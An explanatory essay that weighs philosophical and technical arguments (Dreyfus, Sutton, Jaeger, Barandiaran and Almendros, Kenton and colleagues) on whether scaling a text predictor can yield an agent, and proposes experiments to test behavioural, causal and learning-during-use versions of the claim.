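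## Whether scaling a text predictor can produce an agent

AI systems that make fewer errors can finish longer tasks, but some critics think that no number of finished tasks would make a text predictor an agent. Their argument, which is older than language models, is that predicting how a text continues differs in kind from acting to achieve a goal, so scaling will only produce better prediction.

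### The tree and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument when AI research was about ten years old. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in most of these areas programs quickly managed the easy cases and then almost stopped improving. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus remarked that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a phrase he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

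Dreyfus asked what kind of barrier the field had reached. Progress might be getting steadily harder, as it does for an object approaching the speed of light, or researchers might be facing a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. He thought it was a discontinuity. A chess player first notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves, whereas programs could only work through moves. His argument has two premises:

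1. Existing programs work by following explicit steps.
2. Much of human intelligence depends on something that no number of explicit steps provides.

It follows that better programs of the same type will not have that intelligence. The argument depends on the second premise, which the image of the tree doesn't support. The image shows only that early success doesn't guarantee later success, and that is also true of methods that eventually work.

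Events since 1965 have supported Dreyfus better on translation than on chess. He complained that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by extending the existing method to work through far more moves. In translation, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and Dreyfus was right that adding to it would not lead to good results. Programs that learned from large amounts of text succeeded instead. A barrier to one method can therefore disappear when researchers switch to another, so it matters exactly what today's developers are scaling.

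### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, applies a similar argument to language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he said that these models learn what a person did in a given situation, not what happens when one does it. For Sutton, a system without goals merely behaves. His reasoning runs as follows:

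1. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people would say.
2. An agent has a goal, which makes some actions better than others, and it learns from the consequences of its actions.
3. Pretraining involves neither, because predicting a text does not change what comes next in it.
4. A better text predictor is therefore no closer to being an agent.

The argument moves from "only more prediction" to "no agency" between the third and fourth statements. The third is about how developers train the model, and the fourth is about the model that results. A model can differ from what it was trained for, just as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who also want to prove theorems. Much of the training text describes people pursuing goals, and representing those goals can help a model predict it. In a chess game, for example, it helps to represent what each player is trying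 to do when predicting the next move.

Patel also argued that predicting trillions of tokens should require a model of the world. Sutton answered that the language model only mimics people who have one. But a sufficiently accurate imitation of someone pursuing a goal might have to change plans when that person would, and then it is unclear what the imitation lacks. Sutton's premises do not rule this out, so he needs evidence that imitation does not achieve it.

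When Patel pointed to the model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that such systems can have a goal in mathematics, to find the proof, which their developers have in some way given them. But he objected that mathematics is like planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. If his concession is right, a system built on a text predictor can have a goal in at least one field, and the dispute is about how far beyond mathematics that extends.

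Patel compared pretraining to childhood, when people learn much by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which infants and squirrels do without examples. In his view, humans were agents long before they were imitators. Developers of language models use the opposite order, training them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

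Sutton said that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. His example was AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games and was stronger than AlphaGo. But AlphaGo started from records of human games and beat the best human players. The example supports a forecast that learning from experience will eventually do better, but it doesn't show that a system that starts by imitating people can't become an agent.

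### Agents as organisms

Other critics start from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that agency depends on autopoiesis, the ability of a living thing to manufacture itself. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, which in turn keep the cell going. Nobody gave the cell its most basic goal, which is to continue existing, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Jaeger therefore holds that agency depends on how a system is organized, not on its size or scale.

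Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use three conditions, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets:

- *Individuality:* the system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity:* its need to survive makes some things good for it and others bad.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* the system is the source of what it does. A patient whom a nurse looks after in hospital benefits from the nurse's actions but is not the agent of them.

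They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. People build and maintain the models, developers set the measure of success, and a prompt starts each response. They define agents as systems that maintain themselves and get their goals from doing so, and argue that no language model does this at any size, so none is an agent. This definition closes the gap that Sutton's argument leaves between "only more prediction" and "no agency".

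Barandiaran and Almendros allow the definition to cover a self-sustaining network of habits as well as a metabolism. For example, a person who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes philosophy, and writing it keeps her a philosopher. They also treat the third condition as partly a matter of degree. A model that writes out a plan and then reads it back shapes its own later behaviour, so it depends less on the original prompt.

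### Three definitions of agency

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "agent" in three senses. In the behavioural sense, a system is an agent if it keeps pursuing a goal as obstacles change. A thermostat does this very weakly. It keeps a room warm when someone opens a window but can do nothing if the heater breaks, whereas a person would mend the heater or borrow another. Behavioural agency therefore comes in degrees, according to how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome.

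Goal pursuit can also appear quite suddenly, because small gains in reliability add up over a series of obstacles, just as they do over the steps of a long task. An observer might say that one system pursues its goal and a slightly less reliable one does not, although the two differ only in degree.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a causal definition: agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance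 of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. The two figures change places, so a mouse that wants cheese on the right should try to go left. A mouse that finds this out and switches is an agent by this definition. One that keeps trying to go right was only following a habit that used to work.

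This definition makes Sutton's distinction more precise. Kenton and colleagues say that a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it can no longer adapt. They count the policy together with its training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Pretraining on a fixed body of text does not respond to such changes. If a command that saves files began deleting them, the text would stay the same, and so would a model trained on it.

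A model with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour in response to its input. If a prompt explains that the save command now deletes files, or the input shows this happening, the model may use another command. That would be adaptation of the kind the definition requires, even though pretraining alone had produced the ability. Whether a given model adapts reliably has to be tested.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a difficulty with the causal definition. It requires a diagram with some variables for the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is. The same situation can be drawn without those variables, but then Kenton and colleagues' procedure no longer finds an agent. Anyone who uses the definition as a test should therefore decide beforehand which rules to change.

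| Definition | What makes a system an agent | Could scaling be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | It keeps pursuing a goal as obstacles change | Yes, if it gets past enough kinds of obstacle |
| Causal | It would act differently if its actions had different effects | Yes, if it adapts reliably to what it reads |
| Organismic | It maintains itself and gets its goals from doing so | No, at any size |

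On the first two definitions, the difference between a text predictor and an agent could be superficial in Adler's sense, with scaling raising some underlying ability past a threshold. On the organismic definition, no number of parameters makes a system maintain itself, so as far as scaling goes the difference is radical. (Life presumably developed from non-living chemistry in small steps, so some other quantity may connect the two, but AI developers are not increasing it.)

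For the same reason, no benchmark result can count against the organismic claim. A model could run a company for a year and still not maintain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this. They say their analysis concerns something more fundamental than performance, and they leave open whether language models can operate "as if" they were agents. Accepting their analysis therefore gives people no reason to worry less about what AI systems will do.

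Jaeger uses the definition to forecast that algorithms will not surpass people in general intelligence, which he argues requires agency. He lists seven features of general intelligence and says that algorithms can't deal with four of them, including common sense and ambiguity. This claim can be tested, and it has not held up well. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share much of his outlook, report that language models have passed tests of common sense designed to be hard for them, and can explain jokes. Jaeger could reply that this is only mimicry, but then his claim would no longer predict that models will fail at any particular task.

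### What developers added to prediction

Today's agents combine a text predictor with other software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this type as a language model plus a harness, a program that wraps around the model. The harness writes the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores information and feeds the results back, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Barandiaran and Almendros list five common additions to a raw model: memory, planning, checking its own output, tools, and work with other agents. They compare the raw model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

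The best agent now completes about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional's standard. This is evidence that a system built on a text predictor can pursue a goal. Because developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, it is not evidence that pretraining alone would have been enough.

Better harnesses can't explain most of the gain either. Harnesses such as AutoGPT, which gave language models tools and let them set their own subtasks, appeared in the first half of 2023. The best model at that time succeeded half the time on software tasks of about four minutes, while the best model now does so on tasks of about a working week. Harnesses have improved since 2023, but the general idea has changed much less than the results. Most of the gain must have come from better models, through some mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

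Pretraining alone is unlikely to account for today's agents. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, o3 improved on GPT-4o by more than GPT-4.5 did, even though o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had a lower one. The comparison is imperfect because all three models had some training after pretraining, and the index measures benchmark performance rather than agency.

### Adding an ability or drawing it out

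Reinforcement learning could matter this much for two reasons. It might give a model abilities it did not gain from predicting text, or it might help the model reliably use abilities it already had. Raschka leans towards the second view when he says that later training lets a model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

Training that only draws out a model's existing abilities can look exactly like training that adds new ones. Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so anyone who tests it 20 times will probably conclude that it can't do the task. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time and seem to have gained an ability, though it could already do every step.

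Researchers can tell the difference by giving the base model many more attempts. In this example, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000 attempts. If a further-trained model reliably completed tasks on which its base model failed in every one of 100,000 attempts, that would be good evidence that the later training had added something. The tasks should have many possible answers, since a model that picks at random will eventually get any multiple-choice question right.

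Patel suggested that the two kinds of training are also linked because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to work with, and pretraining lets a model get some. If a developer can run 10,000 attempts at a task, a base model that succeeds once in ten million attempts will almost certainly never succeed, so training has nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will provide about ten successes. Better prediction could therefore raise the chance of success gradually until it passed a threshold where reinforcement learning suddenly began to work.

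AlphaZero needed no such start because even random play wins some board games, which gave it something to learn from. Random text almost never forms a working program, so a system that began with random text would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers can lower the ability a system needs at the start by rewarding partial progress, a method that Sutton helped to invent. In chess, for example, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, so the move can be rewarded before the game ends. Partial rewards are harder to design when nobody can tell whether the work is going well.

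If this account is correct, both camps are partly right. Scaling up pretraining would not produce an agent by itself, as Sutton says, but it would determine which goals a developer could then train the model to pursue. If later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a developer could turn a new base model into a capable agent within weeks, whereas other people would have more warning if training has to add abilities one by one.

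### What odd failures prove

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems. They argue that intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, that no single scale can rank it, and that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people find strange. They therefore reject an inference that sceptics often draw from mistakes no person would make. When a model writes a working program and then miscounts the letters in a word, these sceptics conclude that it lacks some essential ingredient and is only pretending to do the rest.

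An absurd error would place a system far below humans only if all minds lay on one scale. Optical illusions make people see things that aren't there, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss image classifiers that mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, so these errors came from a different method of recognising objects.

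The same reasoning applies to success. A high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else a model can do, and completing freelance projects doesn't show that a model would pursue a goal in every setting.

Taken too far, though, this defence could excuse any failure. Scattered odd mistakes are weak evidence of a missing ingredient, but a pattern of failures that someone predicted from its absence is much stronger evidence, particularly if the pattern persists as models improve. Barandiaran and Almendros suggested one such pattern when they wrote that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them to. That prediction has held up poorly, since Patel described models that stop partway through a mathematics problem, write that they have taken the wrong approach and start again.

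Sutton's prediction has been more accurate. Models still don't carry what they learn in one job over to the next unless somebody saves it for them. This happens because their parameters are fixed, and it affects large models as well as small ones. It is good evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show how hard that would be to add.

Krakauer and colleagues suspect a deeper deficit, a lack of intelligence as distinct from capability. Intelligence for them means doing more with less, as a mathematician does by applying one idea to many problems. A vast collection of calculators could be extremely capable without being intelligent in this sense, and they think language models may be closer to the calculators. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, the collection would count as intelligent if it achieved enough different goals. A list of failures can't settle this disagreement,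 because the two sides would describe the same failures differently. The disagreement also doesn't decide whether the system is an agent, since a collection of calculators in a good harness might still pursue a goal past many obstacles.

### Results that would settle each version

To test whether pretraining is enough for behavioural agency, researchers could give base models, from small to very large and with no later training, the same tools and the same simple harness. Each prompt would need to include a few examples of completed tasks, because base models continue text instead of following instructions. Partway through each task, a file would go missing, a website would stop responding, or a tool would return an error. The researchers would also have to exclude records of AI agents at work from the pretraining text, because a model that had read thousands of them might only be imitating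 them.

If larger base models overcame more of these obstacles, scaling would be producing behavioural agency with only the harness added. If every model failed, the next step would be to measure how much reinforcement learning each one needed to succeed. Later training would seem to draw out abilities built in pretraining if larger models needed steadily less of it. If they all needed the same large amount, Sutton would have a strong case that pretraining had contributed little towards agency.

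The causal definition calls for a different experiment, in which researchers change what actions do. They could build an unfamiliar set of commands, let a model use them successfully, and then swap the effects of two of them. In one version they would tell the model about the swap, and in another it would have to find out from the results. A system that only imitates the usual procedure would keep using the old command. Researchers should also make changes that don't affect the goal, such as renaming a folder the task never uses, because reacting to every change would not show that a model chooses actions for their outcomes. As with the mouse, the strongest result would be a model that chose an action it had previously avoided, because that action now led to the goal.

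Researchers should run this test on both base models and models trained further with reinforcement learning. If only the further-trained models adapted, reinforcement learning would be supplying the sensitivity to consequences that Sutton finds missing. If large base models adapted too, training on prediction alone would have produced that sensitivity.

Learning during use is the hardest test for current systems and the closest to Sutton's main complaint. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance, so it has to learn a particular client's habits or a company's quirks as it goes along. Patel sees the beginnings of this in how models use the text they are given, and van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning while a model is in use. Sutton replies that such learning should change the network itself, though he also points out that training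 a network on something new often damages what it learned before.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving three copies of a model the same simulated job for several months. One would start afresh each day, one would keep notes, and one would keep notes and have its parameters updated from its experience. If the copy with only notes kept improving for as long as a new employee would, no new architecture would be necessary. If it levelled off early, and larger models levelled off at the same point, more scaling would not solve the problem. The third copy would show whether updating the parameters would.

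None of these results would bear on Jaeger's claim, because a system could pass every test without manufacturing itself. The third condition of the last experiment might be relevant to Barandiaran and Almendros, who accept a self-sustaining network as an alternative to metabolism. A model would start to resemble such a network if it developed habits through its work and those habits led it to seek out the kind of work that sustained them. Jaeger would still not call the model an agent, since people would have built the computer it ran on.
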